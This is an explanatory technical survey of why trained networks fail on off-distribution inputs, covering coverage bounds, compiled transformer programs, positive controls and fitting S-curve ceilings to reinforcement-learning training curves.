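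Longer lists are harder because their numbers lie closer together. For numbers between 1 and 128, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is 7.6 with 16 numbers and about 2 with 64. Single-stage networks make mistakes when the gaps are small, and they fail on lists of consecutive numbers even at the training length. Random training lists are almost never like that, so this weakness barely affects the training loss. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks on lists of 64 numbers between 1 and 256, where small gaps are common, even single-stage networks correctly sorted a run of 64 consecutive numbers.

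Small changes to the set-up had large effects on which algorithm the networks learned:

| Range of numbers | Setting | Share of runs that learned the two-stage algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 128 | Same scale of starting weights in both layers | 26% |
| 1 to 128 | Second layer's starting weights 30% larger | 100% |
| 1 to 128 | First layer's starting weights 20% larger | 0% |
| 1 to 256 | Each number represented by 32 values | 100% |
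| 1 to 256 | Each number represented by 80 values | 0% |

The first three rows come from 100 seeds each and the last two from 70. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a layer with larger starting weights gets larger gradients and so learns the task first. Nearly all runs were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, but most were two-stage when they went up to 512.

In the last two rows, widening the network moved every run to the algorithm that fails on long lists, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer. The more elaborate algorithm isn't always better either. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, single-stage networks handled long lists better. In one comparison, every sorting network with two heads per layer was single-stage, yet all of them sorted long lists.

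### How much the data must cover

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) worked out how much data is enough to settle a behaviour on a two-step task. The input is three tokens. A random table maps the first two to an intermediate result, and a second random table maps that result and the third token to the answer.

If the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) have the same intermediate result, they give the same answer whenever the third token is the same. A learner that has seen them give the same answer a few times can treat them as interchangeable. From a training example with input (a, b, e), it can then infer the answer for (c, d, e). The coverage of a dataset is the set of inputs that such swaps can reach from the training examples. It does not depend on the network.

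Suppose there are n tokens, and the learner must see two pairs agree k times before it swaps them. Chang and colleagues proved that on the order of n<sup>2.5 − 0.5/k</sup> random training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for it to answer all new combinations of known table entries. For k = 1 this is n<sup>2</sup>, and for larger k the exponent rises towards 2.5. They also proved that some two-step tasks need about this many examples when k is 2 or more.

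In their experiments with GPT-2, an early language model design that they trained from scratch, the exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens takes nearly five times as much data. The exponent stayed about the same for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights, and it was also within the predicted range for Mamba, an architecture without attention. A dataset counted as sufficient only if the network generalized within 100 epochs of fitting it. In a longer run, performance on inputs with little supporting evidence improved late, so longer training can replace some of the data.

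Accuracy stayed at chance through 50,000 epochs on inputs that used a table entry missing from training. No learner could have done better, because the tables were random and the training data contained no information about the missing entries. This gap in the training data is more severe than the one in the composition task that Wang and colleagues used to study grokking, where the network had seen every fact individually.

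Some task structures make coverage much harder. If the second token also affects the second step directly, two pairs are interchangeable only when they share that token. With 50 tokens, the ordinary two-step task needed about 20,000 examples. On the modified task, networks still failed after standard training on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations, and a network with 1.5 billion weights did little better. One run reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 epochs, but it had learned separate versions of each intermediate result for different second tokens. Training the model to write out the intermediate result helped but did not solve the problem.

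Coverage can also make a network look more general than it is. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions, such as sorting a string and keeping only its vowels, and tested them on new sequences of the same functions. Accuracy was 70% when every new sequence had the same overall effect as some sequence in training, and 4% when none did. When the functions were random one-to-one tables, so that no two sequences had the same effect, accuracy was zero even for sequences of two functions.

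The networks had learned the training sequences well, with 90% to 100% accuracy on new strings. Since the split into training and test sequences was random, the sequences they failed on were probably no harder to compute. More likely, they failed because a network can fit the data by treating each sequence as a separate function. Networks that learned to write out every intermediate string handled new sequences almost perfectly. Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, showed a similar pattern when the researchers trained it further to predict the output of computer programs. It improved substantially on new programs if the training data contained other programs for the same purpose, and only slightly otherwise.

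### A few long strings or many short ones

More examples of the same kind may add little. In one task, a network must answer "yes" if a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet and "no" otherwise. The correct answer for strings of up to 14 letters is always "no", so a network that always answers "no" fits any number of them. Only strings that contain every letter can rule out that behaviour. About one in 335,000 random strings of 15 letters does, compared with about 60% of strings of 50 letters. At 100 letters the share is about 98%, so making the strings even longer adds almost nothing.

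Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, prove that this pattern holds for a whole class of transformers, those with fixed precision and no position codes. Their bound on the error for long strings is proportional to

1 / (N × a(K)),

where N is the number of training strings and K their maximum length. The quantity a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials, each of which succeeds with probability 1/s. Here s is the size of the alphabet and C is a threshold that depends on the networks involved. Below length C, this probability is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, however many strings there are. With two letters and a threshold of 20, it is about one in a million at length 20 and 56% at length 40. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 590,000, while any further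 increase saves less than half.

The proof assumes an idealised learner that draws weights at random until they fit the data, and its constants are too large to give developers a usable number. Henry and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary transformers with the Adam optimizer on three kinds of task, including the one with 15 letters. They used ten seeds and kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly. They then tested the networks on strings five times as long as those in training. Training on longer strings often improved accuracy more than training on a larger number of short strings with the same total length. More complex tasks needed longer strings and more of them, while the size of the network made relatively little difference.

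Long strings settle how a rule continues to greater lengths, but they may give no information about other kinds of new input. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that no amount of training data is enough for every division of inputs into seen and unseen, even with only a few candidate rules. For the approval rule, one request from a contractor is more useful than a million more from employees.

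### Signs of an underdetermined behaviour

When the training data fit more than one behaviour, the typical signs are a perfect fit to those data, different behaviour across seeds on inputs outside the training distribution, and a quick repair after training on a few well-chosen examples. D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to the first two signs in 2022. According to the summary in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), models with equal accuracy on ordinary held-out data behaved differently under stress tests. Disagreement between runs also helps to find examples for the repair, because when two runs disagree on an input, the correct label will show that at least one of them is wrong. For tasks where a program can check the answers, *Teaching by Failure* (2025) proposes a related loop that generates new inputs, collects those the model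 gets wrong, and trains the model on them.

This explanation can be correct even when runs with different seeds all behave the same way. All five of Ma and colleagues' ordinary transformers made the same mistake, because training favoured simple functions in every run. Runs can also agree by chance. If 26% of runs learn one algorithm and the rest learn another, as in the sorting task, five runs will all learn the same one about 22% of the time.

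Seeds can also disagree because training is slow, as Gray (2026) found in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*. A transformer learned to predict a row of cells, each of which changes to the parity of itself and its two neighbours. These three cells can form eight patterns, and in each run Gray left one pattern's outcome out of the loss. After 50 epochs, only 8 of 80 runs had learned the missing outcome. Gray then trained for 220 epochs for the patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. The data determined the missing outcome because the network had to predict several steps ahead, and a wrong outcome in one step causes errors in the next step in cells that are included in the loss. With a single step, the data would have left the outcome open. The training loss helps to distinguish slow training from data that leave the answer open, since in Gray's task a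 network with the wrong outcome still makes errors that raise the loss.

A network with limited depth can also fit its training data perfectly. None of Li and colleagues' one-layer networks learned the nesting rule, although they fitted the training strings as well as the deeper networks did. Perhaps one layer cannot express that rule, or perhaps training always leads to a different one. Training directly on the inputs where they fail would help to tell which, as with the one-layer networks that failed to count to 60.

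If adding a few examples doesn't fix the failure, that is only weak evidence against the original data having fit more than one behaviour, because the network can memorise the new examples as exceptions. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), where transformers learned two rules for continuing sequences of numbers, a small amount of data for one rule could even stop a network from generalising on the other, while a larger amount could help it generalise. A successful fix can also mislead, because easier examples also help with behaviours that training has trouble finding, as they did for long chains of lookups. In that case the network had failed to fit its original training data, so the developer should record the training loss before adding examples to help tell the two problems apart.

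## Interventions that separate the explanations

When a network fails on new inputs, a developer can change only one part of its training and see whether the failure goes away. The four explanations predict different results for such tests.

### Training directly on the failing cases

In a positive control, the developer trains the same architecture on the kind of input that fails. If an assistant makes mistakes on requests from contractors, the developer adds contractor requests with correct answers to the training data, trains a fresh copy of the network and tests it on other contractor requests. If the copy gets them right, some setting of the weights produces the behaviour on those inputs, and training can find it. The original failure then most likely came from the original data.

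The test requests have to be new because a network can memorise the ones it trains on. By Song and Ye's estimate of storage capacity, a network with about 13,000 weights could store 10,000 yes/no answers without learning a rule.

The training data must also still include the inputs that the network already handles. If every request came from a contractor, the network could answer all of them correctly by asking when an even number of the other four conditions hold. That rule gives the wrong answer for every request from an employee, so learning it would not show that the network can express the full approval rule.

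In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran what amounts to a positive control on BERT, an early language model. Each problem consisted of facts and if-then rules about a person called Alice, and BERT had to decide whether another statement about her followed. They generated problems in two ways. In the rules-first method, they drew facts and rules at random, then worked out which statements followed. In the labels-first method, they chose which statements were true, then drew facts and rules that agreed with those choices. Both methods can produce any problem, but with different frequencies.

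A network trained on rules-first problems scored 95.5% on new six-step rules-first problems but 57.3% on six-step labels-first problems. A network trained on both kinds scored 95.6% on a mixture of the two, so one set of weights can handle both. However, when Zhang and colleagues changed the labels-first method slightly, so that statements had more alternative proofs, the second network's accuracy fell to 55.2%. A successful positive control therefore shows that a network can answer the kind of input tested correctly, but the network may still not have learned the general rule.

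The networks were partly relying on shortcuts. In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for 92.7% of problems with 80 rules, since every extra rule gives another way to prove something. Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the data so that, for problems with up to 80 rules, the number of rules no longer predicted the answer. With the same amount of training data, accuracy on six-step labels-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. This suggests that the original data only partly determined the behaviour. Removing every shortcut would be much harder, since balancing even one combination of three such features would have meant generating at least 56 times as many problems as they kept.

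A failed positive control is weaker evidence than a successful one. The control can fail even when the model can express the behaviour, either because the behaviour is hard for training to find, as with a large hidden parity, or because the run was too small, as in the early runs on four-step lookup.

### Compiling a program into weights

If a control fails, a developer can still show that the model can express a behaviour by constructing weights that produce it. Zhang and colleagues did this for BERT. In their network, the first layer parses the text and each later layer applies all the rules once to the statements proved so far. The network solved every problem of up to ten steps, so the trained networks' failures cannot be explained by BERT being unable to express the reasoning.

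Setting weights by hand is laborious. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, introduced a programming language and a compiler that turns its programs into transformer weights. An ALTA program has three parts:

- Variables store information at each position of the input. The compiler usually gives each possible value of a variable its own entry in the list of numbers at that position.
- Attention heads copy the value of a variable from one position to another.
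- If-then rules update the variables. The compiler gives each rule one unit in the feed-forward network, which is active only when all the rule's conditions hold.

All layers share the same weights, so each layer repeats the same step, like a loop in an ordinary program.

One of their programs computes parity by passing a running answer from left to right. Each position stores a parity, which starts as its own bit, and a flag that shows whether this parity is final. At first, only the start marker before the bits is final, with parity 0. In each layer, a position whose left neighbour has just become final adds the neighbour's parity to its own, with 1 + 1 giving 0, and becomes final too. For the string 101, the three positions become final with parities 1, 1 and 0, so the answer after three layers is "even".

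This takes seven rules and two attention heads, whatever the length of the string. It needs no chain of thought and no numbers that grow with the input. It does need one layer per bit, so it doesn't conflict with the proofs that, under certain assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity.

### Supervision from a program's steps

A compiled program can also supply feedback on intermediate steps. Shaw and colleagues ran each program on the training inputs and recorded the variables before and after every update. They then trained the feed-forward network to reproduce these updates, while the compiler set all the other weights. This is a much easier search than ordinary training, because the network learns only one step and the attention heads already work.

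They compared the program that passes parity between neighbours with two others. One passes parity along in the same way but finds the neighbour by its position number. The other counts the ones in a single layer and looks up whether that count is odd. Every network was trained on strings of up to 20 bits and was perfect at those lengths.

| Training signal | Accuracy on 21 to 40 bits | Accuracy on strings with more than 20 ones |
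|---|---|---|
| Steps of the neighbour program | 100% | 100% |
| Steps of the position-number program | 52% | 51% |
| Steps of the counting program | 78% | 50% |
| Final answers only (best of eight designs) | 65% | 52% |

Feedback on every step was enough for only one of the three programs. Shaw and colleagues explain this by whether each program is minimal for the training set. A program is minimal if removing any rule, or any condition from a rule, would change an output on that set. If a program is not minimal, the training data do not determine some of its compiled weights. They proved that when a program is minimal and the penalty on large weights is mild, any small change to a single weight in the compiled feed-forward network makes the training objective worse. Even then, training may fail to find those weights, and changing several at once could improve the objective.

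This test involves no training. A developer runs a program on the training inputs, deletes the parts those inputs never use, and tries the reduced program on new inputs. Strings of up to 20 bits never use the counting program's entries for more than 20 ones or the position-number program's codes for positions beyond the 20th, but they use all seven rules of the neighbour program. The reduced programs failed in the same places as the networks trained on their steps. But the test requires a known program for the behaviour, which developers lack for most of what language models do.

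Networks trained only on final answers behaved like the counting program and failed on strings with more than 20 ones. Some of them had 40 layers, enough to run the neighbour program on every test string, so they failed even though they could express a solution. Training may have favoured the counting program because it needs fewer layers. It did not favour the program with fewer rules, since the reduced counting program has 31 and the neighbour program has 7.

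The results were similar for SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. An ALTA program solves the whole benchmark, and its reduced version is perfect on even the hardest test sets. But ordinary transformers with between 2 and 256 layers in each half of the network scored 4% to 11% when the test required longer sequences of actions than those in training. Even the networks with two layers in each half fitted the training data, so the data also allow a shallow solution that generalizes badly. Ordinary training can therefore produce a different solution even when a program passes the minimality test.

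### Compiled and trained solutions on graphs

In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compared compiled and trained graph attention networks, in which each point of a graph repeatedly receives information from its neighbours. They compiled breadth-first search, which explores outwards from a starting point in all directions at once, and Bellman-Ford, which finds shortest paths. They trained networks on both of these algorithms and on depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before turning back.

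Saldyt and Kambhampati tested the trained networks on larger graphs than those in training. Average accuracy was 94.8% for breadth-first search, 86.6% for Bellman-Ford and 11.8% for depth-first search. The best depth-first run reached 21.0%, although accuracy was about 99% at the training sizes. They suggest that gradient descent is best at learning algorithms that can do many steps in parallel. To check whether depth-first search did worse because its step-by-step records were longer, they also tried breadth-first search with records that added one neighbour at a time, and accuracy was still 92.9%.

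Saldyt and Kambhampati did not compile depth-first search, so trained networks may still fail on it because they cannot express it. The evidence for the other two algorithms is better but incomplete, because the compiled networks use additions to the standard design, one of which ties a network to a single graph size. The clearest comparison is in very small networks, where about 500 weights are enough to compute Bellman-Ford exactly, but the best network trained from 1,024 random seeds reached only 88.8%. Training also found different solutions from the compiled ones. Even accurate networks predicted the algorithms' intermediate states well only in the first few steps.

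### Starting training at a known solution

Once a developer has weights that produce the desired behaviour on new inputs, they can train from those weights on the original data and keep testing on off-distribution inputs. This shows whether training keeps the solution when it doesn't have to find it first.

If training keeps the solution once the model has it, and restores it after the developer shifts the weights slightly, the original training probably failed because it didn't reach the solution. The behaviour would then be search-hard (difficult for training to find) or slow to learn. The shift is needed because, without weight decay, the gradient is zero at zero loss, so the weights would not change whichever rule they express.

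Suppose the network starts with the full approval rule and trains on data without contractors. The contractor weights receive no gradient from these data, so training would not correct a change in them. Weight decay could then move the network towards the four-condition rule while its training loss stayed low, which would show that the data do not fully determine the behaviour.

If the network drifts away from the solution and its training loss falls, another function fits the training data better, and more training of the same kind is unlikely to help. If the loss rises, the training steps may be too large for the network to stay at a sharp solution, or a penalty on the weights may be pushing it away.

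Few such experiments seem to have been published, and they used small networks. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) came close to one in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. They built an LSTM that recognises strings of any length made of a's followed by equally many b's, by counting up for each a and down for each b. They also trained LSTMs of the same size from random weights in 3,360 configurations. The best of these first failed at 73 a's, although its training loss was almost the same as the built network's.

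Lan and colleagues then calculated the loss at points around the built network. With either of two common penalties on large weights, nearby networks had a lower loss but worse accuracy. The built network needs some weights of 127 or more to count without errors, so such penalties greatly increase its loss. But even the weakest penalty they tried was about 700 times the built network's prediction loss, so these results may not apply to the much milder penalties developers could use.

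Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, did continue training from known solutions. They took small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, set their weights to values that solved three tasks almost exactly, and trained them with Adam for 1,000 passes through the data. The table shows the percentage by which the test loss exceeded the lowest possible value. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sizes of the weights, and the L2 penalty to their squares.

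| Task | At the start | No penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Balanced brackets | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

All nine runs drifted away from the solution. Without a penalty, the training loss fell slightly while the test loss rose, as would happen if the networks were overfitting. The drift was small, and each result comes from a single run. The test loss also barely reflects failures on long strings. In the first two tasks, strings with more than 20 a's have a combined probability below 0.1%, so a network could lose the ability to count past 20 with almost no effect on the test loss.

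Abudy and colleagues also tried penalizing networks by the number of bits needed to write them down. A weight of 1/10 takes few bits, while 0.02234 takes many because as a fraction it is 1,117/50,000. Gradient descent cannot use such a penalty, so they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to the weights and keeps the better networks. Starting from known solutions to six tasks, the algorithm stayed within 0.8% of the lowest possible test loss. With no penalty except a cap on the network's complexity, it ended with test losses up to 38.4% above the lowest possible. Only the objective differed, so it must have caused the drift away from the known solutions.

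Saldyt and Kambhampati continued training their compiled networks too. Average accuracy fell to 81% for one algorithm and 82% for the other, but the best runs kept 98% and 100%. The outcome depended heavily on the order of the training examples. This suggests that noise from small batches can move a network away from the compiled weights, even though the data are compatible with them. They also report that further training led Zhang and colleagues' hand-built logic network away from its correct solution.

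Compiled weights are unusual because many are zero and a few are large. Training may therefore move away from them but still be able to keep other weights that express the same behaviour. None of these experiments tested whether training would restore a solution after a small, deliberate change to its weights.

Training sometimes favours a hand-built solution. For simplified attention layers that predict a number from examples in the prompt, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports that ordinary training finds weights very close to a known construction. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) prove that a closely related algorithm achieves the lowest training loss for one such layer. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) proves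 that training nearly reaches a construction if the weights that the construction does not use start at zero.

### Changing how the same network learns

A developer can also keep the architecture fixed and change only the optimizer, the order of the examples or the supervision. If any of these changes produces the behaviour, the architecture can express it. The curriculum for multi-step lookup proved that the architecture could express that task, without anyone constructing a solution.

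As with added examples, the original training loss helps to interpret the success. If the first run still made errors on its training examples, training had difficulty finding a solution. If it fitted them perfectly, the training examples did not fully determine the behaviour on new inputs.

The choice of optimizer can make this kind of difference. In Pascanu and colleagues' experiments on forgetting, networks trained with Shampoo also stored their information in fewer dimensions than networks trained from the same starting weights with AdamW, a variant of Adam, or with plain gradient descent. The researchers define a model's "effective expressivity" as the range of solutions that an optimizer can reach. But experiments on forgetting are only indirect evidence about off-distribution behaviour.

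The right optimizer depends on the behaviour. Pascanu and colleagues mention SAM, an optimizer that looks for flat solutions, which often generalize better. But SAM could make it harder for transformers to learn the parity of long inputs, because their solutions to that task are sharp.

Extra supervision does not always help. In Saldyt and Kambhampati's experiments, average accuracy on depth-first search was 11.8% with step-by-step records and 16.5% without them. Accuracy on the other two algorithms was also slightly higher without records. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the model cannot express depth-first search or training just has trouble finding it.

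Success generally proves that a network can express the behaviour. Success with chain-of-thought supervision is an exception, because it does not show that the same network could give the answer directly.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that only one explanation applies and that the developer judges success on new off-distribution inputs.

| Test | Inexpressible | Search-hard | Slow | Underdetermined |
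|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for longer, changing nothing else | Fails | Fails within any realistic budget | Succeeds | Usually fails, but may move to another rule |
| Positive control | Fails on new cases, even if the network memorises its training cases | Usually fails, unless the added cases make the search easier | Succeeds with enough steps | Succeeds, often quickly |
| Build the weights by hand | Impossible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
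| Reduce a known program to what the training data use | No program fits the architecture | Reduced program works | Reduced program works | Reduced program often fails, but can work if a different program also fits the data |
| Start at a known solution and shift the weights slightly | No solution to start from | Training restores it, unless it is very sharp | Training restores it | Training does not fully restore it, though the training loss stays low |
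| Change only the optimizer, order or supervision | Fails | Succeeds if the change gives training a usable signal | Succeeds, but sooner or later than before | May switch to another rule that fits the training data |

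## Reading a ceiling from a training curve

The simplest way to test whether a behaviour is slow to learn is to keep training, but a developer may not be able to afford a long enough run. A cheaper way is to fit a curve to the scores so far and extend it. The level the curve approaches is the ceiling, the score that unlimited compute would give with the same training recipe. If the ceiling is below the score the developer needs, more training of the same kind should not be enough.

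### An S-shaped law for reinforcement learning

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues fitted such curves to the reinforcement learning of language models on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Their formula for the share of correct answers R after an amount of compute C is

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>).

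R<sub>0</sub> is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C<sub>mid</sub>, the midpoint, is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. With B = 2, the model has made 80% of its total gain at twice the midpoint and 94% at four times. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), mostly on a model with 8 billion weights. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems held out from training. The fits usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early scores often did not follow the S shape.

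Some changes to the recipe moved the ceiling:

| Recipe | Ceiling A | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers allowed | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, so a developer who compared only short runs would have rejected both. In experiments on an earlier recipe, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and the loss function also affected the ceiling. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers or rescale the rewards, mainly changed how fast the score improved.

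The division between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that affect speed is not strict. Khatri and colleagues list the selection of training problems among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in one of their experiments, dropping problems the model had already mastered raised the ceiling. When they reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, most ceilings stayed within 0.02 of each other, the margin of error they estimated from three repeated runs. In these tests, even the precision of the last layer made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model. Whether a choice raises the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe.

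Early fits predicted later scores well. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the scores up to 100,000, with a ceiling of 0.645. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining (the long first phase of training on general text), to the same data. Its ceiling was 1.0, or 0.74 when they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours.

This was an easy test, however. According to the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second half of the run can have added only about 0.03 to the score. The S-curve correctly predicted that a nearly flat curve would stay nearly flat, but this doesn't show that it can predict a ceiling while scores are still climbing.

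### Different ceilings that fit the same early scores

Suppose that a model starts with a score of 0. The table gives its score at three levels of compute for three S-curves.

| Ceiling A | Midpoint | Steepness B | Score at 10 | Score at 100 | Score at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 350 | 0.85 | 0.046 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

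At compute 10, the first two curves differ by about 0.002. A score based on 1,000 answers has a random error of about 0.007, and reducing that error to half the difference would take roughly 38,000 independent answers. At compute 1,000, one model gets less than half the answers right and the other more than four fifths.

The early scores agree because, far below the midpoint, the formula is approximately A × (C/C<sub>mid</sub>)<sup>B</sup>. When B is 1, doubling both the ceiling A and the midpoint C<sub>mid</sub> leaves this unchanged, so early data can determine their ratio but not the ceiling.

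If the developer knew B, training up to compute 100 would separate the first two curves. In practice, the developer has to estimate B too, which makes the curves harder to tell apart. The third curve stays within 0.007 of the first up to compute 100, where the first has made half of its total gain. A developer who needs a score of 0.9 would reach it at compute 1,800 on the second curve and at about 4,600 on the third, but never on the first.

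### Tests of extrapolation in 2026

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a log-linear law, under which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They trained a 14-billion-weight model in two runs, one on mathematics problems alone and one on mathematics and coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

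Both laws fitted the first 200 steps closely, explaining over 99% of the variation in the average score and 85% to 99% on individual benchmarks. This is expected, because a short stretch of an S-curve is almost straight on a logarithmic scale. A developer could not have told from these steps which law to trust, and since a log-linear law has no ceiling, the S-curve's good fit was not evidence that a ceiling exists. In the later steps, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the mixed run levelled off more like the S-curve.

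The forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics and the average score, but less reliable for coding and planning.

The fitted ceilings were even less stable. For the mixed run on one coding benchmark, the ceiling was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. The model scored 36.7% at step 200, which was 11.8 points below the first estimate but only 1.3 points below the second. For the mathematics run on another benchmark, the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. Cheng and colleagues warn that these numbers do not establish long-run ceilings.

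Studying long runs takes less compute in chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained small language models on human games, then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Of the four model sizes in their main comparison, only the smallest, with 20 million weights, came close enough to levelling off for them to estimate a ceiling. They judged that estimating one for the larger models would take roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning per run. For the main analysis they instead used a log-linear law, which describes how fast a model is improving but not where it will level off.

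### A ceiling belongs to a recipe

In Shen and colleagues' ten runs with the smallest model, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. The networks had the same size and design but differed in how long they had pretrained on human games. Better-pretrained networks had higher ceilings.

A developer can also go past a fitted ceiling by changing the recipe. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied Khatri and colleagues' formula to a model with 7 billion weights. The highest fitted ceiling for reinforcement learning alone was 74.3 points on a set of mathematics benchmarks. The same starting model reached 76.9 when they instead trained it to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

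*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case. The models had to choose the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. A problem's difficulty is its lookahead, the number of steps a model must search ahead to tell the right next step from a wrong one. When training included lookaheads of up to 256 from the start, a model with 600 million weights levelled off at about 45% accuracy. With a curriculum that raised the maximum lookahead by 8 at a time, the same model reached 98%. A developer who had seen only the first curve could easily have concluded that the architecture was the limit.

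The size of the increases also mattered. Progress stalled at a maximum lookahead of 128 when the maximum went up by 64 at a time, and at 192 when it went up by 32.

Huang and colleagues also used a different curve that levels off to estimate the greatest lookahead each model could learn with unlimited compute. For the 600-million-weight model, the estimate was about 324 when training started from pretrained weights and about 120 when it started from random ones. The pretrained version actually reached 244, so 120 cannot be the limit of what the architecture can express. Within one family of models, the estimated ceiling rose with size, from 51 at 410 million weights to 82 at 1.4 billion and 235 at 2.8 billion. All three are below the 324 estimated for the pretrained 600-million-weight model, from another family, so the number of weights alone does not determine the ceiling.

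A ceiling fitted to a training curve can be evidence that more of the same training will not produce a behaviour, but it cannot show that the model is unable to express that behaviour. Performance can also level off when the model could express the behaviour but training has trouble finding it, or when the training data are also consistent with other behaviours.

### Sudden transitions

Extrapolation works only if early gains help predict later ones. Suppose that B is 20, the starting score is 0 and the ceiling is 1. Halfway to the midpoint, the score is about one in a million, and at the midpoint it is 0.5. The formula can describe this jump afterwards, but no practical test would detect it in advance. If scores have been flat so far, any ceiling fits them as long as the midpoint is far enough ahead.

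Models learned hidden parities and division modulo 97 only after their scores had stayed flat for a long time, and we can't tell from formulas for the length of such delays whether a delay will end. On four-step lookup, someone fitting a smooth curve to the scores for up to a million training questions would hardly have predicted the perfect score at two million.

A smoothly rising average over many behaviours may extrapolate well, but it doesn't predict when any one of them will appear. A developer who wants an assistant to ask for approval on unusual requests needs that particular behaviour, and the average could keep rising without it.

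The choice of score also affects how smooth the curve is. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two games and found that the average number of points changed too unevenly to extrapolate. They instead used a chess-style rating based on matches in which two agents play the same game levels and the one with more points wins each level. This rating rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, and forecasts remained accurate at up to 100 times the compute used for fitting. In one game, however, there was a stretch, not visible in the overall trend, where the best model size did not grow with compute. Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments. Because the rating only compares agents with each other, it can also keep rising even if the agents never learn a given behaviour.

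### What to measure

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on problems from the same collection as the training problems. In their runs with smaller batches, this score kept improving after scores on other benchmarks had stalled. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run, accuracy on one mathematics benchmark rose from 75.5% to 87.4%, while accuracy on a test of software tool use fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. A ceiling for inputs like those in training may therefore be far from the ceiling for other inputs.

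For the approval assistant, the developer should fit a separate curve to its accuracy on unusual requests. The fit requires scores at several compute budgets, preferably spaced by a constant factor such as two, and at more than one model size. Repeated runs with different seeds show how much of the difference between two ceilings is due to chance. The developer should also leave the last part of each run out of the fit and check whether the curve predicts it.

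The estimate of A needs an interval. One way to get it is to fix A at a range of values, fit the remaining parameters for each, and keep every value of A whose curve matches the scores to within their random error. With 1,000 answers per score, the interval for the worked example at compute 100 would include both 0.5 and 1.0, so reporting either as the ceiling would be wrong.

The uncertainty interval for a ceiling narrows as a run approaches that ceiling. Huang and colleagues calculated their intervals by refitting the curve to resampled parts of each run. Their model with 1.4 billion weights had reached a lookahead of 75, and the interval for its ceiling was 78 to 83. Their model with 2.8 billion weights had reached 133, and its interval was 175 to 315. They consider the lower end of the second interval reliable and the upper end only indicative.

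If the curve is still rising, the developer can report a lower bound instead of a ceiling. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does this for a different problem, where the score rises as researchers sample more prompts for a fixed model. It also describes every ceiling as the limit of one sampling process, and a developer can likewise describe a ceiling as the limit of one training recipe.

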